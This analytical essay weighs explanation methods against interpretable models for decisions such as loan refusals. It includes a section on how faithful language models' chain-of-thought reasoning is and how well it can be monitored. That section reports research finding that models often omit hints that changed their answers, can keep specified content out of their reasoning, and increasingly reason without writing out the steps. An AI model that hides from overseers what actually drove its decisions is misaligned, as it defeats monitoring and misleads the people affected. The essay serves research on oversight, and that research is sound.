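Developers can tolerate unreliable explanations more easily than applicants can. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations are useful for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion may not be serious. A developer can test what an explanation suggests, as researchers did when they swapped the metal markers in X-rays, and loses only an afternoon if it is wrong. A refused applicant usually has no way to test the explanation and may spend two years acting on a mistake.

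In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 76.5% said the methods had helped significantly or moderately. But 44.1% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% either hadn't tested faithfulness or had assumed it. Respondents chose methods more often because they were easy to use (52.9%) or popular (47.1%) than because they had rigorous research behind them (29.4%). Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who liked the methods may have been more willing to answer the survey.

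Even experts can find it hard to follow up a hint from an explanation. Afroogh and colleagues describe a network that chose brain scan protocols based on text. Deleting the words that an explanation highlighted made the network much less accurate, which suggests that it relied on them. But specialists found that the highlighted words often missed the clinically decisive clues. The explanation may have correctly shown that the network was using poor clues, or it may have left out other important words that the deletion test failed to reveal. Afroogh and colleagues point out that developers then have to debug both the network and the explanation.

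### Explanation cards

If an explanation is informative only alongside facts about the model's complexity, its provider should supply those facts too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers add a card stating how far the explanation holds and which conclusions people can draw from it.

Günther and colleagues give the example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year, so she will be 34 when she applies again. She is assuming that the advice will still hold at that age, and that saving more than $14,000 won't count against her. With a complex model, either assumption could be false even though the bank's statement was true. Günther and colleagues argue that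 the applicant can't take it for granted that no bank would use such an erratic model.

A sample card for a decision tree trained on German credit data advises an applicant to open a savings account and put in 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, the advice also holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Few applicants would have guessed that opening one could lose them the loan. Changes to housing or other loans make no difference, but a change of job or in the number of dependants might.

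Anna's lender could do the same. Her card could state that two years in the job will get her a loan if she keeps her steady income and low debt. Ben's card could state that moving will not help him while he has no steady income.

Cards for SHAP are more complicated. In a model that adds up separate contributions, as Lender B's does, changing a feature changes its SHAP value by exactly as much as it changes the prediction. Moving would change Ben's postcode value from −2.5 to +2.5 and raise his score by 5. At Anna's lender, income and postcode interact, so the change in a feature's SHAP value no longer matches the change in the score.

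Günther and colleagues show the same failure in a model that predicts heart disease. A chart of SHAP values for similar patients suggested that one patient's predicted risk would rise with age, but when they changed only that patient's age, the risk fell as age increased. Their card varies the age of each of the 50 most similar patients and plots the range of resulting changes in predicted risk on the chart. If the range is too wide, the doctor knows not to use the chart to predict what the model would do.

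The cards are a sensible answer to both theorems because they report how the model behaves near the case, so people don't have to infer it. But Günther and colleagues developed them for tables of data, not images, and leave tests with real users to future work. Sometimes a card will show only that the explanation is useless. The recipient also has to trust whoever fills in the card, which is a risk because people can build models whose explanations hide bias.

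### Whether to repair the field or abandon it

Researchers disagree about whether these problems call for better foundations or a different goal. Moshkovitz and colleagues want to repair the foundations. They used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and only 11% included a study with users. (The language model agreed with human readers on 88% of a small sample of answers.)

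Faithfulness tests were more common, at 56%. But Moshkovitz and colleagues note that different tests measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another. They want researchers to state who an explanation is for and what that person should be able to do with it, then check whether people do that task better.

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that useful methods often come before theory, as happened with deep learning. They reply that deep learning made measurably better predictions while the theory lagged behind, and that research on explanations has no comparable sign of progress. This seems right for feature attributions, but it is less true of counterfactuals, which they themselves praise for having a clear and testable goal.

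Afroogh and colleagues want researchers to stop offering users post-hoc explanations of complex models, though they would keep the same tools for developers. They argue that explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one is paradoxical. If the simpler model is complete and faithful, the original was never really opaque and people could have understood it directly. If the simpler model is incomplete or unfaithful, people need a third model to explain how the two are related, then a fourth, and so on.

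The argument does not support its full conclusion. An explanation of one decision can be true without describing the whole model. "A favoured postcode would have got you the loan" is true of Anna, and the lender can confirm it without a third model by rerunning her application with such a postcode. If someone found a complete and faithful account of an opaque network, most people would call it a success rather than a paradox.

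Afroogh and colleagues would have experts test and certify what a system does instead of requiring explanations. They compare this to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. The comparison works for systems that have been through something like a clinical trial. But in a trial, researchers give people the drug and observe what happens, while developers usually test a model on old records, and the pneumonia model with the asthma rule would have passed that kind of test.

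Neither group defends sending a refused applicant a list of attributions and leaving her to interpret it. Premise 3 is therefore well supported for the feature attributions that firms commonly use, at least when the model is complex. It is less well supported for narrow claims that a lender can confirm by running the model again. Those claims can help confirm or rule out a fault that somebody already suspects, but even an unreliable explanation may be better than none for finding a fault that nobody suspects.

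## Models simple enough to read

A lender with a model that people can read doesn't need LIME or SHAP, because the model is its own explanation. Rudin thinks organisations should use such models for serious decisions wherever they can. Rudin's argument has four steps:

1. A post-hoc explanation must misdescribe an opaque model somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could simply replace it.
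2. People can't tell which explanations are the wrong ones, so they can't rely on any of them for a serious decision.
3. A readable model avoids this problem, and on tables of data with meaningful features it usually predicts about as well as an opaque one.
4. Organisations should therefore try to build a readable model, and use an opaque one only if no readable model performs as well.

The first two steps are too strong, because a lender can confirm some narrow explanations by running the model again. But the argument holds without those steps, since there is little reason to depend on post-hoc explanations if a readable model would work equally well.

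Rudin suggests two rules that would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use an opaque model. The stronger rule would forbid deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good readable one exists. The weaker rule would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. She concedes that the stronger rule could discourage companies from useful work if governments applied it too broadly. Companies also have a financial reason to resist it, because they can charge for each prediction from a secret model but not from a model made of a few rules that anyone can copy.

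Witzel, Gonnet and Snider make a related proposal in *Explainable AI Policy* (2024), asking policymakers to distinguish built-in from post-hoc explainability in high-risk uses. They run a company that develops explainable models, so they would benefit from such a policy.

### Points, rules and curves

A scoring system gives whole-number points for a few features and adds them up. Anna's lender almost has one already, but its postcode bonus depends on income. The lender could instead give 3 points for a steady income and 1 point for each of the other three features, with a pass mark of 5. All sixteen kinds of applicant would get the same decision as before. Anna would have 4 points, and she could see at once that either of the features she lacks would get her the loan.

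Doctors have devised hundreds of scoring systems by hand, but software can also choose the points from data. Rudin describes a program called RiskSLIM, which considers whole numbers from −10 to 10 for each feature and minimises:

average prediction loss + λ × number of features with non-zero points

The loss is larger when the model gave a low probability to what happened, and λ is the penalty for each extra feature. One of the resulting systems predicts whether people released from prison will be arrested again within three years. It gives up to two points for the number of prior arrests, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and it subtracts one for being 40 or older. The published risks follow 1/(1 + e^(1 − score)). With no prior arrests, a 45-year-old scores −1, which is a 12% risk, and a 22-year-old scores 1, which is a 50% risk.

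A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a person decides the prediction. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used a program called CORELS to build rule lists from the Broward County records behind the COMPAS dispute. One of them reads:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge within two years.
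- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, predict no new charge.

CORELS minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With the penalty of 0.005 used here, an extra rule has to correct at least 0.5% of the training predictions to be included. The program can discard most possible lists without trying them, so it can prove that no other list built from the same conditions does better on the training data.

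Angelino and colleagues used 6,907 records and tested the lists ten times, each time on people left out of the training. Lists very similar to this one were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge. Both figures varied by almost 2 percentage points between tests, so neither was clearly more accurate. But the list uses only age, sex and the number of prior offences, while COMPAS uses more than 130 factors.

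Neither result is impressive, since predicting "no new charge" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time. However, the rule lists also matched random forests, which combine many decision trees, so the low accuracy is probably due more to how unpredictable new charges are than to how short the lists are.

A generalised additive model uses a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

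score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …

Here b is a constant, and each f is a curve that software learns from data. Suppose a lender's income curve rises steadily from 0 points at £10,000 to 30 points at £30,000 and then stays flat, while its debt curve falls steadily from 20 points for no debt to 0 at £8,000. An applicant with an income of £20,000 and debts of £2,000 gets 15 points from each curve. Anyone can read those numbers off two graphs, and unlike SHAP values, they are the actual calculation. Explainable boosting machines, the type of model behind Amsterdam's Smart Check, learn their curves through many small corrections, each to the curve for one feature.

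A sum of separate curves can't represent a bonus that depends on two features together. The sum that comes closest to the scores at Anna's lender would give her 55 points instead of 50. Many additive models therefore include some pairwise terms, each of which people can read as a map with one feature on each axis.

### Whether readability costs accuracy

Many people assume that readable models must be less accurate. DARPA, the US military's research agency, illustrated this trade-off with a chart when it announced a programme on explainable AI, but Rudin points out that the chart was not based on any data.

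On real tabular data, readable and opaque models usually differ little in performance. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on twenty datasets and, after 68,500 runs, concluded that there was no strict trade-off. Mathias Kraus, a co-author, had helped create an additive method that did well in the comparison. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. A team including Rudin won a prize with a readable additive model instead, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two approaches on FICO's data.

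Other comparisons are less favourable to readable models. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which the best readable method trailed random forests by an average of less than 5% in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUC. The review calls this modest, but an AUC loss close to 0.1 would be serious in a hospital, and is about the size of the 0.09 lead that neural networks had over logistic regression in the pneumonia project.

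Whether readable models are less accurate can also depend on the measure of accuracy. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, built models to identify students at risk of failing and to estimate house prices for tax inspections. The readable and opaque models had similar overall accuracy. The opaque models did better only on measures tailored to the task, such as how many of the cases in the top-ranked quarter were correct. This measure matters to a school that can afford tutoring for only a quarter of its students.

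Readability can improve accuracy. Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data. Most published comparisons use fixed datasets, so they leave out this advantage.

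An organisation may still have to try several readable methods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at yes-or-no predictions, such as whether someone will repay. Methods that search for very compact models took significantly longer to train.

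### Many good models for the same data

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate readable models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models whose error on the training data is within a chosen margin θ of the best:

error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ

The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that a simple one can closely approximate, in which case the simple model is also accurate. Anna's lender is a small example, because its original formula and the simpler scoring system make identical decisions.

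Few people can measure the whole set of good models, but a simple test can suggest whether it is large. If very different algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset, many good models probably exist, and it is worth looking for a readable one. Semenova and colleagues also fitted increasingly complex decision trees or polynomials to 52 public datasets. In every case, added complexity reduced the error at first but eventually made very little difference.

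*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that simple models are especially likely to match the accuracy of complex ones on data about people. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events that no application form records, such as losing a job the following year. A complex model can't predict those events either, and it may fit chance patterns in the training data that don't hold for new applicants. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin accepts that the argument may be weaker for problems with little randomness.

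Even a large set of good models may contain no readable ones. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared many trained models and kept those whose average squared error was within 15% of the best. For California house prices, all 16 models it kept were boosting models. For wine quality, all 27 were either boosting models or large collections of decision trees. A more thorough search might have found a readable model.

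### Images, text and very long formulas

Rudin's case is strongest for tables in which each column means something, such as income or age. A single pixel or a fraction of a second of sound means nothing by itself, so a model built from a few of them would not be readable. Deep networks are also much more accurate on images and sound. Babic and colleagues point out that an equally good simple model may be very hard to find, or may not exist.

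For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with prototypes, which are parts of training images that the network has learned to treat as typical. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training set. The similarities determine the classification, so they are not a post-hoc explanation. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from. But an ordinary deep network still calculates the similarities, so a doctor using one of these networks could see which part of an earlier X-ray matched a new one without knowing which shared features produced the match.

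A simple model can make a prediction about a text by adding up a number for each word or short phrase. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (2022) uses a language model to help set those numbers and then discards it. Using more phrases tends to make the simple model more accurate but harder to read.

Long formulas are also a problem with tabular data. An additive model of the later pneumonia data could have 46 curves and more than a thousand pairwise maps. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, says the maps that explainable boosting machines learn are often so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts each map to a single smooth hill. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairwise maps.

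A decision from a long model can still have a short explanation. Rudin describes a lender that refuses anyone who meets any of hundreds of conditions, such as having a short credit history and a bad past loan. A refused applicant needs to see only the condition she met, but an auditor deciding whether the whole model is acceptable would have to read every condition.

Even short models can confuse people. Bell and colleagues found that users predicted the output of readable models no better than that of opaque ones. Users who saw a diagram of a decision tree often assumed that the top feature was the most important, even when it wasn't.

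### Foundation models for tables

The evidence that readable models do well on tables comes mostly from comparisons with older opaque methods. Since 2025 the strongest competitors have been tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on many tables. They can make predictions for a new table without further training, as *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) describes. A lender would supply its past loans and their outcomes along with a new application, and the network would predict whether the applicant will repay.

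The main public comparison is TabArena, which uses 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026). It ranks methods by Elo, a chess rating system based on how often each method beats the others. In October 2026, *Thinking in Depth* (2026) ranked 37 methods, and the top eight were all tabular foundation models. The leader, TabFM, was rated 1,883, against 1,483 for the best version of LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees. A gap of 400 points means that TabFM should beat LightGBM about ten times for every loss. None of the top 18 methods was simple enough to read. A month later, *TabAbax* (2026) ranked 99 methods, and another foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, won about 95% of its comparisons.

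These results weaken the claim that readable models are as accurate as opaque ones on tabular data, but they don't show how much accuracy a lender would lose. Elo ratings are based on how often a model wins, not by how much, so a model that was very slightly better on every dataset would have a perfect record. The gap could be tiny for loans, where so much depends on chance, and large for some other task. A lender can measure it by comparing its readable model with a foundation model, which is quick to run. Rudin approves of using opaque models in this way.

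### Readable models with bad data or a bad target

A short model is easier to check for false entries, though somebody still has to check them. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1% of answers, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain an error. If errors are independent, about 73% of surveys with 130 answers will contain at least one, compared with about 3% of entries for the rule list, which needs only three facts.

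The rule list also reproduced the racial gaps in COMPAS's errors, although it doesn't use race, wrongly flagging Black defendants much more often than white defendants. Angelino and colleagues suggest this is because the Black defendants in these records tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Anyone can see how the rules turn those differences into different predictions. Readers can also object that the first rule flags every 19-year-old man, even one with no prior offences, but no 19-year-old woman with the same record. The rules don't show whether new charges are a fair measure of crime, which is as much a problem for the rule list as for COMPAS.

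Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent formula for allocating donated organs that uses sensible medical factors but also lowers a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. They use it to show that people can understand a system and still not trust it. But the example also shows the value of readability, because anyone who read the formula would see the penalty and could demand its removal. In an opaque model, the same penalty could go unnoticed for years.

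### Waiting when a readable model is available

If a readable model is as accurate as an opaque one, holding back the opaque one sacrifices very little. The lender can use the readable model now, and applicants still benefit from better predictions. This conclusion requires only a weak form of premise 2, that reading a model makes some faults easier to find, as it did with the asthma rule. The remaining losses are mostly analysts' time and the profits of companies that sell secret models, which seem minor compared with thousands of decisions about loans or bail.

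Deciding who must prove what is harder. No company can show that a readable model doesn't exist, because even the CORELS certificate covers only rule lists made from a particular set of conditions. Rudin's weaker rule is more workable, especially if outsiders can try to build a readable model from the same data. The comparison should include the measure that matters for the decision and the results for different groups, since two models with the same overall accuracy can make mistakes about different people.

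The readable model will often be slightly less accurate. A loss of one percentage point would mean 100 more wrong decisions for every 10,000 applicants, and the lender would have to weigh those against faults it might never find in an opaque model. Babic and Cohen (2023) think organisations should face this trade-off openly instead of relying on post-hoc explanations to avoid it. A hospital that wants software to read X-rays usually has no fully readable model to choose, so waiting for one would leave it relying on its doctors alone.

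## Explanations given by language models

Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to build a language model that is interpretable by design, so the advice to choose a readable model is of little help. But language models can generate written explanations for their outputs on request. Organisations use these models to screen job applications, summarise case files and advise on claims. A lender could give one Anna's payslips, bank statements and covering letter, and receive a refusal with a clear paragraph explaining it.

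Researchers have tested models on narrow tasks of this kind. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Pan Li, 2026) used them to predict which customers would leave a company and how long patients would survive, and to explain the predictions in ordinary language. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether pieces of code had security flaws.

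Li and colleagues distinguish four things that can be examined in a language model: the network's internal calculations, the raw reasoning it writes before its answer (the chain of thought), a summary of that reasoning, and the explanation shown to the user. Each step away from the calculations can lose information or distort it. For example, a summary may leave out a doubt or a change of direction.

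Even the lender may not see the raw reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers only summaries of what its reasoning models write, while Anthropic can return the raw text, a summary or neither. Anna would normally see only the final explanation.

### Testing written reasoning with a hint

The standard test of whether written reasoning is faithful has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
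2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to the one in the hint.
4. Check whether the written reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

A lender could do the same with an irrelevant trait. Suppose it adds a favoured postcode to Anna's file and the decision changes from refusal to approval. If the reasoning for the approval mentions only her steady income and low debt, it omits the postcode, which is what changed the decision.

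Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 gave models prompts with a built-in bias, such as an answer attributed to an authority. The bias influenced the answers, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention it.

Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write at length before they answer, and these do better on the test. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, January 2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary model from the same company. Later that year, Anthropic tried six kinds of hint. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates a little before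 they levelled off.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, using 498 exam questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and a model's size had little to do with it. The type of hint mattered a lot:

| Hint | Influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
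|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The first two hints in the table most resemble the contents of a real case file. A benefit claim may well come with an earlier decision on the same claim or a note giving a senior colleague's opinion.

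These rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 59%, 39% and 74.8% in the three studies. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, that he judged acknowledgment more generously, and that the company hosting the model may have updated it. When he judged the same 10,276 runs with a different procedure, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. A vendor's claim that its model is "75% faithful" would therefore mean very little without details of the test.

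The test also detects only one kind of fault, so reasoning that mentions the hint may still be wrong about everything else. And the researchers must choose which hint to add, so they face the same difficulty as someone testing an opaque pneumonia model for patterns like the asthma rule.

### What reaches the applicant

Young also compared how often the reasoning and the final answers mentioned the hint, using a rough count of telltale words such as "professor". About 87.5% of the influenced runs mentioned it in the reasoning, but only about 28.6% did in the answer. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

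This may be harmless on an exam question, since the instructions were only to give an answer. But a lender that pastes the model's final answer into a letter would send Anna the part of the text least likely to mention what influenced the decision.

Most of these tests put the hint directly in the question, whereas a lender's model would find most of its information in attached documents. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this difference matters. They asked 15 open-weight models for views on topics such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and included information about the user's preferences, either in the user's message or through a retrieval tool. The information was a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or a browser history, from which the model had to infer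 the preference.

Gema and colleagues required the reasoning not just to mention the information but to record a decision to tailor the answer to it. This distinction is useful because the reasoning could mention Anna's postcode but attribute the decision to refuse her only to her debts.

Among answers that followed the preference, all 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the information. The gap between the message and tool conditions ranged from 8 percentage points for one model to 77 for another. An instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap for seven models, but in some cases only because their reasoning recorded the decision less often when the information was in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would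 monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

These were preferences of the user, so the results don't show how often a hiring model's reasoning leaves out an applicant's ethnicity. But the conditions in hiring are similar. An application rarely states the applicant's ethnicity, and a model would have to infer it from a name, a school or a club in an attached document. Most of the models' reasoning was least reliable when they had to infer the preference from an attached document. An employer can check for such bias by changing the name and running the application again. It shouldn't assume that the name made no difference just because the written reasons don't mention it.

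### Answers that need no written reasoning

If a model can solve a hard problem only by writing out the steps, the steps must contribute to the answer. This used to be a good reason to expect written reasoning to be at least partly faithful, but it is getting weaker as models get better at solving problems without writing out the steps.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

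According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model AISI had tested could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

Even older models probably never needed much written reasoning to decide a simple loan application. Newer models need less of it, which matters more for a long benefit claim or a complicated medical history, where people might have assumed that the model had to reason in writing. If it doesn't, the written reasoning may be a faithful record of how the model decided, or a plausible account of a decision the network reached some other way.

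AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The reasoning about one loan would be far shorter. A lender that told its model never to mention postcodes might therefore get reasoning that omits them even if they affected the decision.

In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without writing out their steps when initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes to a network's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. Wang and colleagues call these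 two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence linking text prediction to unwritten reasoning and wants every leading laboratory to publish its own figures.

Ordinary progress in language models seems to be making one kind of explanation worse, so better explanations would need deliberate work. This is a problem for anyone who wants to delay deployment in the hope that explanations will improve with time.

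*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. In tests on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, it made the reasoning easier to monitor in all three. It also helped with models whose reasoning had not been degraded. For example, monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses from the reasoning.

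But reasoning can be informative about an output without giving its cause. Any reader told falsely that Anna's debts are too high could still predict that she would be refused.

### Reading many cases instead of one

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to someone who reads a lot of it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

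An auditor is better placed than an applicant to find an improper influence because the auditor can read several decisions. Suppose the influence changes five decisions and is mentioned in the reasoning 70% of the time, independently across decisions. The chance that it is mentioned in none of the five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, so an auditor who reads all five will almost certainly find it. Anna, who has only her own case, has a 30% chance of seeing no mention of it. The auditor's advantage shrinks when mentions are rare. For one of Young's models, the earlier-conversation hint was acknowledged only 13.9% of the time, and at that rate the auditor would miss it in all five cases about 47% of the time.

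Reading thousands of cases takes a lot of staff time, so an organisation might use other language models to do it. Li and colleagues tried this with the security task. They gave three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and the models voted on whether each analysis was correct. For the main model tested, their verdict matched the human one 42% of the time. Labelling every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time. Across the three models tested, the OpenAI models labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

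In one case, the model claimed that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, would cause a program to reserve too little memory. The judges accepted this claim unanimously, but two human reviewers rejected the analysis. The claim was wrong because the function that measured the text and the functions that copied it would all have stopped at the same null character. So an expert may need to read a model's reasoning even when the record of it is complete.

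### Looking inside the network

Another approach is to study the network's calculations instead of its prose. As a network processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for internal features, which are patterns in those numbers that correspond to something a person would recognise, such as debt. The network forms these features itself, unlike the four features on Anna's application.

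Researchers first find patterns in the model's activations. They may use a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a given concept from the activations, or a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations down into many separate patterns. They then trace which patterns strengthen or weaken others on the way to the answer. This chain is called a circuit. Finally, they test the circuit by changing a pattern and running the model again. If the answer doesn't change as expected, the circuit is wrong or incomplete.

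In Anna's case, researchers might find a pattern for "favoured postcode" that raises the chance of approval only when a pattern for "steady income" is also active. If they switched the postcode pattern on and the refusal became an approval, the lender would have evidence about what causes its decisions that a written explanation cannot provide.

Li and colleagues used probes on DeepSeek-14B's activations in 200 code-checking tasks to detect whether the model's reasoning included steps such as identifying a flaw. The probes achieved AUCs from 0.84 to 0.98, but a classifier that read only the text did about as well. The model was rereading its own reasoning at the time, so the probes may simply have detected what was already written there.

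Li and colleagues then tested whether the pattern for identifying a flaw affects the model's output by holding it at its average value while the model worked. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Doing the same to randomly chosen patterns changed between 5 and 11 verdicts, so the effect on verdicts was only borderline statistically significant. The intervention also removed the identifying step from 13 of the 27 analyses that had contained it, which is somewhat stronger evidence. They conclude that the pattern can influence the answer, but don't claim to have shown that the written reasoning is faithful.

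Their other study looked for the mechanism by which an authority's opinion changes a model's answers to factual questions. Seven analyses failed to isolate a compact mechanism. The methods may have missed one, or the calculation may be spread so widely through the network that it has no short description. If it is spread out, a true account of the lender's decision would be too long for anyone to use.

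Researchers can also try to make written reasoning more open by changing a model's internal activations. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes pushing activations in a direction associated with acknowledging hints. The overall rate of acknowledgment changed substantially for only one model, Gemma-3 12B. Even an increase would be hard to interpret, because the push may make the hint more influential by drawing the model's attention to it, or may lead the model to mention hints that had no effect.

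Interest in this work is high. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 617 conference papers, 31% were about explanations based on concepts, including sparse autoencoders, 19% were about the mechanisms inside networks, and 18% were about feature attribution and heat maps. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research that aims at a scientific understanding of networks from most of their criticism. This seems fair, because a partial finding about how a network works can be valuable to science long before anyone can use it to explain a decision to an applicant.

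### What the lender could tell Anna

None of these methods yet gives a refused applicant a complete and tested account of why a language model turned her down. The lender can still answer narrow questions by changing one fact in her file and running the model again. Because a language model can give different answers to the same input, the lender should repeat this many times and report how often the decision changed.

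Pan Li proposes tying the explanation more closely to the prediction. One language model writes an explanation of the patterns in the data, another uses it to make predictions, and a third revises the instructions when the predictions are poor. The system predicted more accurately than the methods Li compared it with. But Li defines a faithful explanation as one that reflects the true relationships in the data. A lender could meet that definition by correctly describing which borrowers tend to repay, and Anna would still not know what decided her case.

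A more promising design takes the decision away from the language model. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into program code, and running the code produces the answer. The code faithfully shows how the answer followed from the translation. Anna's lender could have a language model read her documents and fill in the four features, then apply the published points formula to make the decision. The explanation of her 50 points would be exact. If the model had misread the starting date on her contract, she could see the wrong entry and correct it.

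As Young notes, this doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into code. An employer that asks a model which of 200 applicants would make a good manager can't write down a formula for the answer, as a lender can for repayment risk.

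## Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

The argument for waiting assumes that people can use a good explanation to check a decision. Suppose a loan officer at Anna's lender sees the system's advice and makes every final decision. An explanation helps the officer check the advice only if the officer ends up rejecting more of the bad advice without rejecting more of the good. Researchers can test this by giving some people advice alone and others advice with an explanation.

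### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) mention a looser standard, which is to rely on the system in situations where it is more accurate than people. This standard is more realistic because users find it hard to judge whether a particular answer is right.

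Suppose the officer alone would judge 70 of 100 applicants correctly, and the system alone 85. Both are right about 60 applicants, only the system about 25, only the officer about 10, and neither about the other 5. They disagree about 35 applicants, so the number of correct decisions depends on when the officer follows the system in those cases.

| What the officer does when they disagree | Correct decisions out of 100 |
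|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 70 |
| Always follows the system | 85 |
| Follows it in 5 of the 25 cases where it is right and 5 of the 10 where it is wrong | 70 |
| Follows it in 20 of the 25 cases where it is right and 2 of the 10 where it is wrong | 88 |
| Follows it only when it is right | 95 |

The system is far more accurate than the officer, but in the third row its advice gains the lender nothing. To beat the 85 the system would get alone, the officer has to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. If she overruled it at random, she would be right in only 10 of 35, or 29%.

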